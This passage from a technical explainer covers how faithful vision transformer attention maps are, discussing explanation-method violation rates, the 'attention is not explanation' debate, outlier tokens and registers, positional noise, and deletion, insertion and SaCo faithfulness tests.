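They removed inputs in three ways (deleting them, setting the attention on them to zero, or replacing them with a blank) and averaged the results. They tested nine explanation methods on several kinds of model. The transformers were VisualBERT and LXMERT, two older models that answer questions about images. For these, the violation rates were:

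| Method | Violations |
|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention, all layers (Chefer and colleagues, 2021) | 21.2% |
| Gradients times relevance scores (Chefer and colleagues, 2020) | 26.5% |
| Last-layer attention times its gradient | 28.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 41.9% |
| Attention times value length | 42.3% |
| Attention rollout | 43.4% |
| Raw attention | 45.4% |
| Partial relevance propagation | 46.1% |
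| Random scores | 46.8% |
| Input times gradient | 50.1% |

Raw attention did barely better than random scores at this task, and including the length of the value vectors improved it by only three percentage points. The three methods that combine attention with class gradients did much better, but even the best was wrong about one time in five.

In these models, raw attention found inputs that mattered more than most. Removing the inputs it ranked highest lowered confidence by 0.136 on average, compared with 0.028 for randomly ranked inputs and 0.318 for gradient-weighted attention. However, the top rank was not a reliable sign that an input helped.

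The test probably inflates the rates because it uses only the sign of the change. An input whose removal raises confidence by 0.001 counts as much as one that strongly suppresses the answer. If the top-ranked input barely affects the output, the sign is close to random. A rate of 45% therefore includes both cases like the dog's ear, which opposes the output, and cases like the wall, which has little effect on it.

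An ablation by Liu and colleagues suggests that both kinds of case are common. On one set of questions about images, raw attention had a violation rate of 40%, and multiplying it by the full gradient reduced this to 6%. Multiplying by only the gradient's sign gave 27%, and by only its size 25%. Liu and colleagues emphasise the sign, but size alone helped just as much, even though it cannot show direction. A plausible reason is that multiplying by size gives less weight to inputs with negligible effects, and most inputs with a large effect on the model's chosen answer support it.

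The image inputs to VisualBERT and LXMERT were regions proposed by an object detector, not patches. The exact rates may differ in a vision transformer, but the problem remains because its attention weights are also always positive.

### Information that bypasses the weights

A map of one layer also leaves out everything that the receiving token already contained. Suppose earlier layers have given the CLS token a cat score of 1.5 by the time it enters the last layer, and the head in the example changes this to 1.46. Even a perfect account of that head would leave almost the whole score unexplained, because the residual connection carried it past the attention block. The MLP blocks also change the score, and they have no attention weights.

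Gandelsman and colleagues measured how much these parts matter in CLIP. They replaced the output that each block adds directly to the final CLS token with its average over many images, which removes anything specific to the individual image. Doing this for all the MLP blocks at once lowered a Base model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, from 70.2% to 67.0%. Two larger models lost less than two percentage points. Doing the same for every attention layer except the last four also made little difference, but including those four reduced accuracy drastically.

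For CLIP, then, most of the direct contribution comes from the last four attention layers, and a map of the final layer covers only one of them. MLP blocks and early layers may still matter, because the experiment left intact their indirect effects through the inputs to later attention layers. Those effects can be large enough to reshape a map. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) finds that MLP blocks give rise to the abnormally large patch tokens, often in plain background, that draw the CLS token's attention.

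### What a late patch token contains

*Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (2023) applied the model's classifier, normally used only on the CLS token, to patch tokens to test what they contain. In deeper layers, the correct class was highly identifiable even from patches that didn't depict it.

An earlier layer may move information about a bird into the token for a patch of sky beside it. If the CLS token attends to that token, the map highlights the sky, but the model may be using the information about the bird, so the map doesn't show that the model relies on the background. In that case, changing the sky's pixels could have little effect, even if the token contributes a lot in the last layer. The contribution maps for CLIP have the same limitation, because they assign each contribution to the token's position and not to the pixels its information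 came from.

Redundancy can produce a similar mismatch. Xie, Li and colleagues point out in *ViT-CX* that several small parts of an image can each be enough for a vision transformer's prediction. If the head and the tail of a fish would each suffice, hiding either one changes little, though both may contribute a lot when present. A masking experiment that hides one region at a time will therefore miss patches that add to the score but aren't necessary for the answer.

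Xie and colleagues also argue that the CLS token's attention weights show how important a patch's vector is to that token, but not what the vector contains. They instead build their explanations from the contents of the patch tokens, using patterns in those contents to mask the image and testing how the output changes.

### Attention that has to go somewhere

A head's attention weights must sum to 1 even when the image contains nothing useful to the head. The head can still add almost nothing to a token if most of the weight falls on tokens with small value vectors. *Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2023) reports this pattern in both BERT and a small vision transformer. In BERT, the weight went to separators and punctuation. In the vision transformer, a head in the last layer put most of its weight on a few uninformative patches, such as background patches, whose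 value vectors were distinctly smaller than those of the others. A token that routinely absorbs attention in this way is called an attention sink.

"Quantizable Transformers" attributes the extreme activations to training that rewards some heads for leaving a token unchanged. This is difficult with softmax, which never gives a weight of exactly zero. When BERT was trained with a modified softmax that can reach zero, its largest activations fell from about 735 to 20, and it predicted missing words slightly better. This is good evidence that the limits of softmax cause the extreme activations, at least in BERT. In the vision transformer, the values on the favoured patches were not as close to zero, so its heads came less close to leaving tokens unchanged.

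The weight on such a patch can still affect the output because it reduces the weights on the other patches. In the cat example, removing the wall from the softmax would raise the weights on the dog's ear and the cat's eye to 0.75 and 0.25. The head's output would fall from −0.04 to −0.25, a change of 0.21, although the wall contributed only 0.06. Removing the cat's eye instead would change the output by 0.23, only slightly more. A heatmap that highlights the wall can therefore mislead readers into looking for an explanation in the wall's content, when its larger effect comes from reducing the other weights.

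### The dispute over "attention is not explanation"

Language researchers argued over attention maps before vision transformers existed. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied models in which a recurrent network reads a text in both directions and a single attention layer combines the resulting word vectors. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the attention weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

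On film reviews, Jain and Wallace found that the rank correlation between attention weights and gradient-based importance averaged 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation with the effect of deleting each word was about 0.30. When they shuffled the weights among the words, the output often barely changed. On classification tasks, they also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the output within 0.01, and the difference was often close to the maximum possible. For one negative review, the trained model attended to "waste", but it gave the same score when they moved the attention to "was".

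Shuffling the weights sometimes did change the output a lot, for example when the model judged from hospital notes that a patient had diabetes. A few words were probably decisive in those cases. Jain and Wallace also acknowledge that gradients and deletion are not a ground truth, and that a prediction may have several valid explanations.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) object that the alternative weights did not come from any trained model. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the parameters that compute them and adjusted them separately for each text, which leaves much freedom to find alternatives when the output is a single number. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that the existence of another explanation doesn't make the original one false.

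They ran four experiments of their own:

- They trained models with the weights fixed to be equal. On two news datasets this made almost no difference (F1, a measure of accuracy, went from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of them), so those tasks couldn't show whether attention explains anything. On the diabetes task, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- They trained the same model with eight random seeds. On one sentiment dataset the weights stayed similar, but for patients without diabetes they varied widely, which makes the alternative weights for those cases less surprising.
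- They used the trained weights in a simpler model that processes each word separately. On the diabetes task it scored 0.753 with these weights, 0.699 when it learned its own and 0.404 with equal weights.
- They trained a complete model to imitate the original's predictions while attending differently. It succeeded, though its weights usually differed less than those from the case-by-case search. In the simpler model, its weights worked badly on three of the four datasets.

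The two papers are more compatible than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace showed that, with the word vectors held fixed, a prediction often doesn't depend on the particular attention weights. That undermines the claim that the model gave its answer because it attended to those words. It doesn't show that training produces arbitrary weights, and the simpler model is good evidence that the weights aren't arbitrary. But weights can indicate which words matter for a task without being faithful to how one model used them. Wiegreffe and Pinter say their own results should caution anyone seeking one true, faithful interpretation from attention.

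A later paper, *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), asks why anyone who wants faithful importance scores should prefer attention to saliency methods, which are designed to produce them. It's a fair question, but switching methods doesn't guarantee better scores. In the violation test on transformers, multiplying the input by its gradient, a standard saliency method, did worse than raw attention.

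The numbers from these text models are a poor guide to vision transformers, which have many attention layers and heads instead of one layer on top of a recurrent network. Shuffling one head's weights might change the output even less, since other heads can carry the same information, while shuffling all of them would probably ruin it. The diagnosis carries over best. Jain and Wallace suspected that the problem arose because the weights were computed over vectors that already mixed many words, then displayed over the original words. When they used an encoder that kept each word separate, the correlation with gradients on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. In the late layers of a vision transformer, each patch's vector likewise mixes information from many patches.

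The same controls also apply here. Replacing a head's attention weights with equal ones shows whether the output depends on them, and training with several seeds provides the baseline needed to claim that attention has changed. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* shows that explanation maps of CLIP-based models can change while the prediction stays the same, so a clean-looking map does not prove what the model used.

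## Noise in image-encoder maps: outlier tokens and how to remove them

Attention maps from image encoders are often bright where the image shows nothing of interest. In some maps, a few isolated patches of empty sky or plain wall are bright while everything else is nearly black. Others have moderately bright patches scattered throughout. Stripes, grids and side-to-side gradients also occur, and they vary little from image to image. These patterns have different causes, so fixing one may not remove the others. The isolated spots are the best understood, because researchers have traced many of them to outlier tokens, which are patch tokens with abnormally large vectors.

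### The discovery of outlier tokens

The original DINO model's attention maps traced objects well, but those of its successor, DINOv2, had bright spots in the background. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (*Vision Transformers Need Registers*, 2023) noticed the problem through LOST, which uses an encoder's features to draw a box around an object without any labels. LOST found an object in 61.9% of a standard set of photographs when it used DINO's features, but in only 35.3% when it used DINOv2's.

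They found that the bright patches had unusually long vectors. In the largest DINOv2 model, which has 40 layers, most patch tokens ended with a norm (vector length) below 100, but a small separate group had much higher norms. A hand-chosen cutoff of 150 put 2.37% of tokens in this high-norm group, or about 6 of the 256 patches in a 224-pixel image. These tokens began to stand out around layer 15, and only after the first third of training. Only the three largest of the six DINOv2 sizes had them, but size alone doesn't explain them, since OpenCLIP (an open reproduction of CLIP) and DeiT III (a model trained with labels) also had them at the smaller Base size.

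The outliers mostly appeared on patches that closely resembled their four neighbours, such as patches of plain background. To see what the tokens contained, Darcet and colleagues trained linear models to predict various things from a single token.

| Predicted from one token | Ordinary patch | Outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Its position in the image (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Its own pixels (error, lower is better) | 18.38 | 25.23 |
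| ImageNet class (accuracy) | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Type of aircraft (accuracy) | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| Type of car (accuracy) | 10.8% | 85.2% |

An outlier token therefore holds less information about its own patch and more about the whole image. In the aircraft test, a classifier using a token from a patch of empty sky can identify the aircraft almost as well as one using the CLS token, which scored 87.3%. Darcet and colleagues conclude that large, well-trained models learn to recognise redundant patches, discard their local content and reuse the tokens to store and process global information.

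Darcet and colleagues gave the model other tokens for this purpose, called registers. These are learned tokens that enter the model alongside the CLS token and the patches, and the model discards them at the end. When Darcet and colleagues retrained DeiT III, OpenCLIP and DINOv2 with four registers each, the outliers disappeared from the patch tokens in all three. The registers added less than 2% to the computation. A single register was enough to remove the visible spots from DINOv2, and it served the same purpose as the outliers had. Classifying aircraft from this register was 71.1% accurate, compared with 73.3% from the outliers in the same kind of model without registers.

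With registers, LOST's success rate rose from 35.3% to 55.4% for DINOv2 and from 11.7% to 27.1% for DeiT III, but fell slightly for OpenCLIP, from 38.8% to 37.1%. For OpenCLIP, LOST used the value vectors, which looked clean even without registers. The value matrix appeared to filter out the spots that were visible in the queries and keys.

Registers have since become common. *ViT-5* (2026) includes four by default at every model size. It shows clearer maps than DeiT III's and attributes the difference to registers and relative position encoding together.

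### Moving the outliers without retraining

Retraining is expensive, and most people who draw attention maps use a model that someone else trained. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, which traced outlier tokens to the MLP blocks, also offers a way to remove them from an existing model. In the Base-size OpenCLIP model, the outliers appear after the MLP of layer 6, and fewer than 10 of that MLP's hidden neurons have consistently high activations on them. In the Large DINOv2 model, the same happens at layer 17 with fewer than 25 neurons.

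The method first finds these "register neurons" and then redirects their activity:

1. Run a sample of images through the model and mark every patch token whose norm exceeds a threshold (75 for OpenCLIP, 150 for DINOv2).
2. For each MLP neuron up to the layer where outliers form, average its activation at the marked positions.
3. Keep the neurons with the highest averages. The paper keeps 10 for OpenCLIP and 45 for DINOv2.
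4. Add one extra token, made of zeros, to the input.
5. During each run, copy the highest activation of each chosen neuron to the extra token, and set that neuron's activation to zero on all other tokens.

The outliers then appear in the extra token instead of the patches. The same procedure can put outliers on any chosen patches, even in the shape of a heart. Copying the register neurons' high activations into random neurons doesn't have this effect, which is good evidence that the register neurons control where outliers form.

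Moving the outlier activity left OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy at 71.3%, while deleting it lowered accuracy by about 20%. The outliers are noise in the attention map, but the model's accuracy depends on them or on something that does the same job.

Another experiment tested whether an outlier loses the content of its patch. A misleading word written on an object can make CLIP misclassify it, and did so in 50.5% of about 1,000 such images. Moving outliers onto the patches with the writing reduced this rate to 7.5%, about the same as painting over the writing (7.6%). This is stronger evidence than the linear models provide, because the loss of local information changed the model's answers.

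### When bright patches do not have large norms

An artifact in an attention map is not always a high-norm token. In DINOv2's largest model, the maps of token norms and attention look almost the same. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) reproduced most of the 2023 findings for that model but showed that the two maps can differ in others. In the smaller Large version of DINOv2, one patch can dominate the attention map although its final norm is not exceptional. The paper calls this a high-attention token, to distinguish it from a high-norm token.

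The mismatch is less surprising given that a vision transformer normalises each token before it computes queries and keys. A long vector therefore doesn't receive more attention just because it is long. Its direction matters because it determines how well the key matches other tokens' queries. Baxevanakis and colleagues found that the conspicuous tokens in this model had unusually long keys but unusually short queries and values.

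Where one measures the norm probably matters too. The last layer's attention depends on the tokens that enter the layer, but Baxevanakis and colleagues measured the norms of the tokens that leave it. In the same model, *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* found that the largest patch norm drops in the last layer, so it looked for outliers one layer earlier. Some of the "high-attention tokens" may therefore have had high norms when the model computed the attention. *SinkPruner* (2026) shows examples from a vision encoder in which attention spikes consistently coincide with high-norm tokens in repetitive regions, so the relationship has to be checked for each model.

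Size is also an unreliable guide. Baxevanakis and colleagues found outliers in the Small version of DeiT III and the Base version of OpenCLIP, but not in the Small or Base versions of DINOv2. The Base OpenCLIP model had much higher norms than the far larger Huge one. A histogram of the norms gives a better idea of what kind of noise to expect in a map of the features:

- In OpenCLIP Base, the histogram has two peaks, and the map has saturated spots.
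- In DeiT III Small, most norms lie between 200 and 900, with a long tail up to 1,400, and the map has diffuse speckle.
- In DINOv2 Base, the norms form one narrow peak, and the map is clean.

Calling the top 2% of tokens outliers without checking the histogram is a mistake, because every model has a top 2%. Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, selected the top 2.37% in the Small DINOv2 model and concluded that outliers mainly carry texture and background structure. That model seems to have no real outliers, so the result may describe ordinary patches with slightly longer vectors.

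Their experiment on registers is more informative. They took a Small DINOv2 model trained with four registers and replaced registers with their average values. Replacing one reduced the similarity between the new and original patch representations by only about 0.01, but replacing a second reduced it by about 0.50, and outlier-like spots returned to the attention maps. This fits the earlier finding that a model needs a place to hold this activity.

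Results from plain vision transformers don't carry over well to other architectures. In Swin, which uses windowed attention, high-norm tokens cluster in meaningful regions instead of appearing as isolated spots. In a model from the PVT family, which reduces the resolution in stages, Baxevanakis and colleagues predicted the position of the top 2% of tokens with 100% accuracy, and they attribute this to the convolutions in its design. The small size of the final grid may be a simpler explanation. It has only 49 tokens, so the top 2% is about one token per image, and if that token is always in the same place, its position is trivial to predict.

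### One outlier on a colour scale

A single outlier can hide everything else in a map. Suppose the CLS token divides all its attention among 196 patches. One outlier gets 0.40, each of the 20 patches on the object gets 0.02, and the remaining 175 patches share 0.20, or about 0.001 each. Most scripts set the brightest colour to the largest weight, which gives these brightness levels:

| | Weight per patch | Scaled to the maximum | With the outlier masked |
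|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier | 0.40 | 100% | not shown |
| Object | 0.02 | 5% | 100% |
| Background | 0.001 | 0.3% | 6% |

The object is almost invisible on the first map, although it receives as much total attention as the outlier and each of its patches receives about 17 times as much as a background patch. It stands out clearly on the second map, even though the model is the same.

Masking is a reasonable way to see the rest of the map, but in this example it hides 40% of the attention. If the script also rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1, the object's share rises from 40% to 67%. A reader who sees only the masked map might wrongly conclude that the model attended mostly to the object. Painting the masked patch black makes this mistake more likely, because black normally means no attention. A separate colour avoids this, and the caption should give the number of masked patches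 and their total weight.

The masked patch might also matter, because an outlier token can hold information about the whole image, and the CLS token may receive information about the object through it. Alternatively, the outlier's value vector may be so small that it contributes almost nothing. Norm-based analysis, which accounts for the length of the value vector, helps distinguish these cases.

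Masking patches because they are bright in the attention map is also risky. A small lesion on a scan may occupy a single patch, and a model that relies on it could produce an isolated bright spot that this rule would remove. A rule based on token norms is safer, but it can miss high-attention tokens with ordinary norms.

### How much cleaner maps improve segmentation

Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026), in *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, compared how well the maps of four published models of Large size separate objects from their background. They averaged the CLS token's attention over the heads of the last layer, counted every patch above the map's mean as part of the object, and compared the result with hand-drawn outlines. On 4,276 images from ImageNet, the scores out of 100 were:

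| Model | Overlap with the object | Pixels classified correctly | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT III | 38.2 | 59.7 | 74.4 |
| CLIP | 47.1 | 72.1 | 76.4 |
| DINOv2 | 52.4 | 76.1 | 82.3 |
| DINOv2 with registers | 53.7 | 74.0 | 81.6 |

DeiT III and CLIP did worst, and their example maps were full of artifacts. Adding registers to DINOv2 slightly improved the overlap but slightly worsened the other two measures. On a second set of photographs, all three measures improved, though only the overlap improved by much (from 52.8 to 55.5).

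The small difference makes sense because the test ignores how far a patch exceeds the threshold, so a single outlier barely lowers the score. In the worked example, the mean weight is 0.005, so the test would select the 20 object patches and the outlier. Twenty of the 21 selected patches would be correct, an overlap of about 95%, even though the object is almost invisible on the heatmap. Nozawa and colleagues describe DINOv2's maps similarly, as having one apparent artifact and otherwise meaningful attention.

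The results also depend on the exact protocol. On the same images, *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* found a lower overlap for DINOv2 with trained registers than for the plain version (33.9 compared with 38.3). Adding an untrained register to the plain version gave 38.9. The two papers' results therefore differ on whether trained registers improve the overlap, but in both, trained registers slightly lower average precision, which doesn't depend on a single threshold.

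Registers look more useful in the Large models that Nozawa and colleagues trained themselves, from scratch on ImageNet with DINOv2's method. The overlap was 51.9 without registers and 63.7 with four. This comparison of the registers' effect is fairer, although it appears to rest on one training run of each kind.

They also found that registers don't guarantee a clean map. When they added a training objective that rewards attention outside a chosen box, a bright patch appeared in the top-left corner of the average map despite the registers. LOST's success rate fell from 58.6% to 42.0%, though other effects of the new objective may have contributed. The overlap score stayed at 63.7, so a segmentation score can fail to reflect an artifact that is obvious in the picture.

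### Grids, stripes and gradients

Some noise depends on a patch's position in the grid more than on its content. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Denoising Vision Transformers*, traced grid-like patterns in patch tokens to the position vectors that the model adds at the input. They had three pieces of evidence:

- When they gave DINOv2 an input of zeros, its output showed a pattern similar to the one on real images.
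- A DINOv2 model trained without position vectors did not have the pattern.
- In a video, the pattern stayed in roughly the same place while the scene changed.

The pattern also occurred in Small and Base models without extreme norms, and faintly in DINOv2 with registers, so outlier tokens can't be its only cause. Yang and colleagues studied the patch tokens, not the attention weights. But each layer computes its attention from those tokens, so patterns in them can carry over into an attention map.

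A detail of the training code can sometimes affect where outliers occur. Darcet and colleagues plotted the positions of outliers in DINOv2 and found vertical stripes, where some positions had an outlier in more than 20% of cases. The original training code shrank the grid of position vectors from 16 by 16 to 7 by 7 without antialiasing, the smoothing that normally prevents such patterns. When they trained with antialiasing, the stripes disappeared. Outliers still occurred more often near the border, probably because photographers tend to put the object in the middle.

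Yang and colleagues remove positional noise by treating the output as the sum of a part that depends on content, a part that depends on position, and a remainder for their interaction. They take many crops of one image and fit the parts so that the content part moves with the crop while the positional part stays fixed to the grid. This is slow, so they train a single transformer block to predict the cleaned tokens directly.

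*DINO-KNN* (2026) uses a cheaper method for DINOv3, the next model in the series. It runs an image of random noise through the model and stacks the resulting patch tokens in a matrix. As the image contains no objects, the strongest patterns in this matrix should mostly reflect position. A singular value decomposition finds the directions of those patterns, which form the columns of a matrix B. For the patch tokens F of any real image, the method then computes

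F(I − BBᵀ)

which removes everything that lies along those directions, and rescales each token to length 1. B has to be computed only once for each model.

DINOv3 needs this correction even though it has registers and a different way of encoding position. According to *What DINO saw* (2026), its rotary encoding was ostensibly meant to keep positional information from leaking into the features. *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (2026) explains that registers alone are not enough because they act on a few tokens, while this noise lies along a few directions that many tokens share. Correcting along directions selected on noise images improved the results, but two controls, one removing the leading directions and the other rescaling all directions, did worse than no correction on four of six models.

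Positional information is useful, and *ElasticDino* (2026) warns that removing it entirely makes the features much worse at representing how objects relate in space. Correcting the output tokens also doesn't change the model's attention weights, so it can improve a visualization of the features but doesn't clean the attention maps of earlier layers.

*DINOv3* (2025) describes another irregularity that is easy to confuse with outlier tokens. With registers, patch norms remain stable, but a few dimensions of the patch vectors have very large values across all patches and images. These dimensions can distort comparisons between patches, though they don't create isolated spots. The paper recommends applying the model's final normalisation layer before using the last layer's features.

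### A clean map can still be wrong

Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, tested whether removing high norms makes a model's maps point to the object. Their maps show how similar each patch token is to the CLS token, which differs from attention but serves a similar purpose. The highest-scoring patch was inside a box around the object in 68.4% of images for a convolutional network trained with labels, and in 42.7% for a vision transformer. Registers removed the high norms from the transformer, but the figure fell slightly, to 41.5%. For OpenCLIP, it fell from 39.8% to 37.6%.

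They then hid parts of the input image. Hiding the highest-scoring half of the patches hardly affected accuracy, and hiding up to 70% did no harm. Hiding the lowest-scoring 70% lowered accuracy by up to 60%. The model therefore needed the bright areas of these maps least.

Shi and colleagues argue that training with one label per image lets information about the object spread into the many background tokens. The effect of limiting how far attention can reach supports this explanation. In a small model, restricting attention to small windows in every layer raised the share of top patches inside the box from 50.1% to 59.8%, but lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 63.9%.

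These results are for similarity maps, so the percentages don't apply directly to attention weights. But they show that removing artifacts is not enough to make a map faithful, because a map without outliers can still highlight regions whose pixels hardly affect the output.

### A diagnostic routine

The following checks can help find the cause of suspicious bright patches in a map. They work best in this order, because the first two only require running the model as it is, while the last requires changing it.

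1. **Plot the token norms.** Use the tokens that enter the layer whose attention the map shows, and make a histogram over at least a few hundred images. Two separate peaks suggest outlier tokens, and the gap between them is the place for a cutoff. A cutoff from another model may not work. Then plot the norms of the suspicious image as a grid and see whether the largest ones coincide with the bright patches.

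2. **Compare layers and heads.** Outliers usually appear suddenly at a particular layer, and the bright spots in the attention maps begin soon afterwards. A patch that is bright in most heads from that layer on is probably an outlier. If it is bright in only one head, it may be something that this head responds to.

3. **Shift the image.** Cut two crops of the same size from a larger photograph, with the second starting exactly two patches to the right, so that the patch boundaries fall on the same pixels. A bright patch that depends on content should move two columns to the left with the scene, while positional noise should stay in the same place in the grid. Outliers can be harder to interpret, because on a uniform wall the model may simply pick a different patch. An average map over many unrelated images, or the map of a blank image, also shows positional patterns.

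4. **Mask the outliers.** Use the cutoff from the first step, show the masked and unmasked maps side by side, and report how much attention the masked patches received. If the object is still not visible, the outliers were not what hid it.

5. **Try registers.** An untrained register is the better test if the model's register neurons are easy to find, because it leaves all the trained weights as they were. Check that the model's predictions stay almost the same, then see whether the spots have moved to the extra token. A published version with trained registers is easier to use, but it is a different model, which may have learned to rely on different parts of the image. Its map can show that registers prevent the spots, but it can't explain a prediction by the original model.

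## Testing whether a map is faithful

If a map is faithful, removing the patches it highlights should change the output more than removing other patches does. Most tests therefore remove patches in order of their value on the map and record the model's confidence. The scores depend heavily on the removal method and the baseline. Comparing a map with a doctor's annotation or a person's gaze measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

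### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test has five steps:

1. Run the model on the intact image and record the probability of the class it predicts.
2. Rank the patches by their values in the map.
3. Remove the top 5% of patches, run the model again and record the new probability of the same class.
4. Repeat until no patches remain.
5. Plot the probability against the share of patches removed and compute the area under the curve.

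A deletion test removes patches from an image in the order the map ranks them, highest first, and measures the area under the curve of the model's confidence. If the map ranks the important patches first, confidence falls early, so a lower area is better. An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the patches in the same order, so a higher area is better.

Suppose an image has four patches and the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9. Removing the patches one at a time, starting with the one the map ranks highest, lowers the probability to 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, for an area under the probability curve of 0.36. Removing them in the opposite order gives 0.85, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, for an area of 0.70.

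A score of 0.36 means little by itself, because it depends on the model's initial confidence and on how easily any damage to the image lowers that confidence. It needs to be compared with the score of a random ranking, using the same model, images and removal method. A map that is bright only in the centre is a useful second baseline, since the object is often there. On 5,000 ordinary photographs, Ayyar and colleagues scored maps by the difference between removing the least relevant patches first and removing the most relevant first. A random map scored 0.02, the centre map 1.26 and AttnLRP, the best method, 8.69.

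With a random ranking, deletion and insertion should give about the same area under the curve, so their difference should be close to zero, provided both tests fill in the missing patches in the same way. This is because both tests pass through images that keep a random share of the patches, such as 10%, 50% or 90%, but in opposite directions.

*TransUNet-GradCAM* (2025) tested maps of a model that outlines foot ulcers. On 200 images, the insertion score minus the deletion score was −0.069 for attention rollout and −0.116 for Grad-CAM, and the paper concludes that rollout was more faithful. But both results are below zero, so a random ranking would probably have done better than either. The difference between the two methods was small (a standardised effect of 0.15).

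Comparisons between models also need a random baseline. Barekatain and Glocker fine-tuned four vision transformers on images of blood cells and breast ultrasound scans. They call DINO the easiest to explain, partly because Grad-CAM's deletion score on blood cells was 0.27 for DINO and 0.82 for Swin. Without the score of a random pixel ranking for each model, it is unclear how much of this gap comes from the maps, because DINO might lose confidence faster whichever pixels are removed.

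They also write that Grad-CAM consistently beat gradient-weighted rollout, but this doesn't match their tables. Gradient-weighted rollout had the better deletion score on the plain ViT and on Swin for both kinds of image. For blood cells the differences were large (0.42 against 0.60 on the ViT, and 0.60 against 0.82 on Swin).

### Black patches and attention masking

The simplest way to remove a patch is to paint it grey or black. But a photograph with black squares is unlike the training images, so the model may respond to the squares themselves. A fall in confidence could then reflect both the loss of the patch's content and the model's response to the square.

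Vision transformers allow cleaner removal of a patch, because they process patches as separate tokens. Attention masking sets a removed patch's scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its attention weights exactly zero. If four tokens have scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, masking the first leaves the others with weights of 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. The mask has to apply in every layer, because other tokens would take in information from the patch in any layer without it.

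Masking patches can also affect the result, because it raises the attention weights on the remaining patches and the model may never have seen an incomplete set in training. But masking adds no false content to the image.

Poolpol and colleagues compared the options in their breast MRI study of September 2026. Their classifier labels a scan of one breast as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. A DINOv3 vision transformer processes the slices of the scan, and a second transformer combines them. They trained it on 792 scans and tested the maps on 116 others. The deletion scores for random rankings and the two best methods were:

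| Removal | Random | Grad-CAM | Gradient-weighted rollout | Random minus Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black patches | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| White patches | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.077 |
| The image's lowest intensity | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.153 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.176 |

With black patches, all six methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, so none was clearly better than chance. The scores are averages over the three classes, and a model that gave the same three probabilities for every image would average 0.333 regardless of the order of removal. The black patches had a value 10 standard deviations below the mean, outside the range of every test image, and probably dominated the model's output.

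Filling patches with the image's own lowest intensity separated the methods from chance almost as well as attention masking did. The problem with black patches therefore seems to be mainly their extreme value rather than pixel replacement itself. They may do less harm in ordinary photographs, where black is within the normal range. The comparison of fills covers only class-specific methods, so it doesn't show how raw attention would score with black patches.

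### Attention maps on breast MRI

Poolpol and colleagues used attention masking for their main comparison, which includes raw attention and rollout:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.512 | 0.505 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.407 | 0.562 |
| Attention rollout | 0.413 | 0.565 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.637 |
| Grad-CAM without class information | 0.475 | 0.528 |
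| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.336 | 0.621 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout without class information | 0.409 | 0.537 |

Last-layer attention and rollout both did clearly better than chance on the deletion test. Rollout did no better than last-layer attention, although its calculation is more complex. Grad-CAM and gradient-weighted rollout did much better than both.

Most of that lead came from computing the map for a specific class. Deleting the patches that a class-specific map ranks highest for "malignant" leaves behind the patches that favour the other classes, so the probability of "malignant" falls faster than with a class-agnostic map, which ranks both kinds of patch highly. To separate this advantage from the rest of the lead, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each gradient method's maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients so that evidence for and against a class wouldn't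 cancel. Gradient-weighted rollout then scored about the same as raw attention on deletion, and Grad-CAM scored worse.

Raw attention looks better here than in the main ranking, at least for finding patches that matter to some output. But it doesn't help a clinician who wants to know why the model chose "malignant" over "benign". Averaging may also discard more than class information, and Poolpol and colleagues don't claim it is the best way to make the comparison.

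The classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans. A poor model can still have a faithful map, since the map only has to match what the model does, but the ranking may differ for a stronger model. Small gaps between scores also call for caution, because GMAR, another gradient-weighted form of rollout, has a deletion score of 0.412 in one of the paper's tables and 0.445 in another, apparently for the same test.

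### The SaCo coefficient

Deletion curves track the model's confidence as patches are removed cumulatively. That confidence may be close to zero by the middle of the ranking, in which case the order of the remaining patches hardly affects the score. In an example from *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024), removing the top-ranked 30% of pixels cut the model's confidence by more than 0.9 for all three maps, one of which was random.

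Their alternative is the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient, or SaCo, which removes each group of pixels separately:

1. Sort the pixels by their map values and split them into K groups of equal size, from G₁ (the highest) to G_K. The usual choice is K = 10.
2. Add up the map values in each group to get its salience, s_i.
3. Replace the pixels of one group with the image's mean value, leave the rest intact, and record the fall in the predicted class's probability, d_i. Do this for every group.
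4. For each pair of groups with i < j, take the difference s_i − s_j. Give it a plus sign if d_i is at least as large as d_j, and a minus sign otherwise.
5. Add up the signed differences and divide by the sum of the unsigned ones.

As a formula,

F = Σ σ_ij (s_i − s_j) / Σ (s_i − s_j)

where both sums run over all pairs with i < j, and σ_ij is the sign from step 4. F ranges from −1 to 1. A random map has an expected score of 0, because about half of its pairs get each sign.

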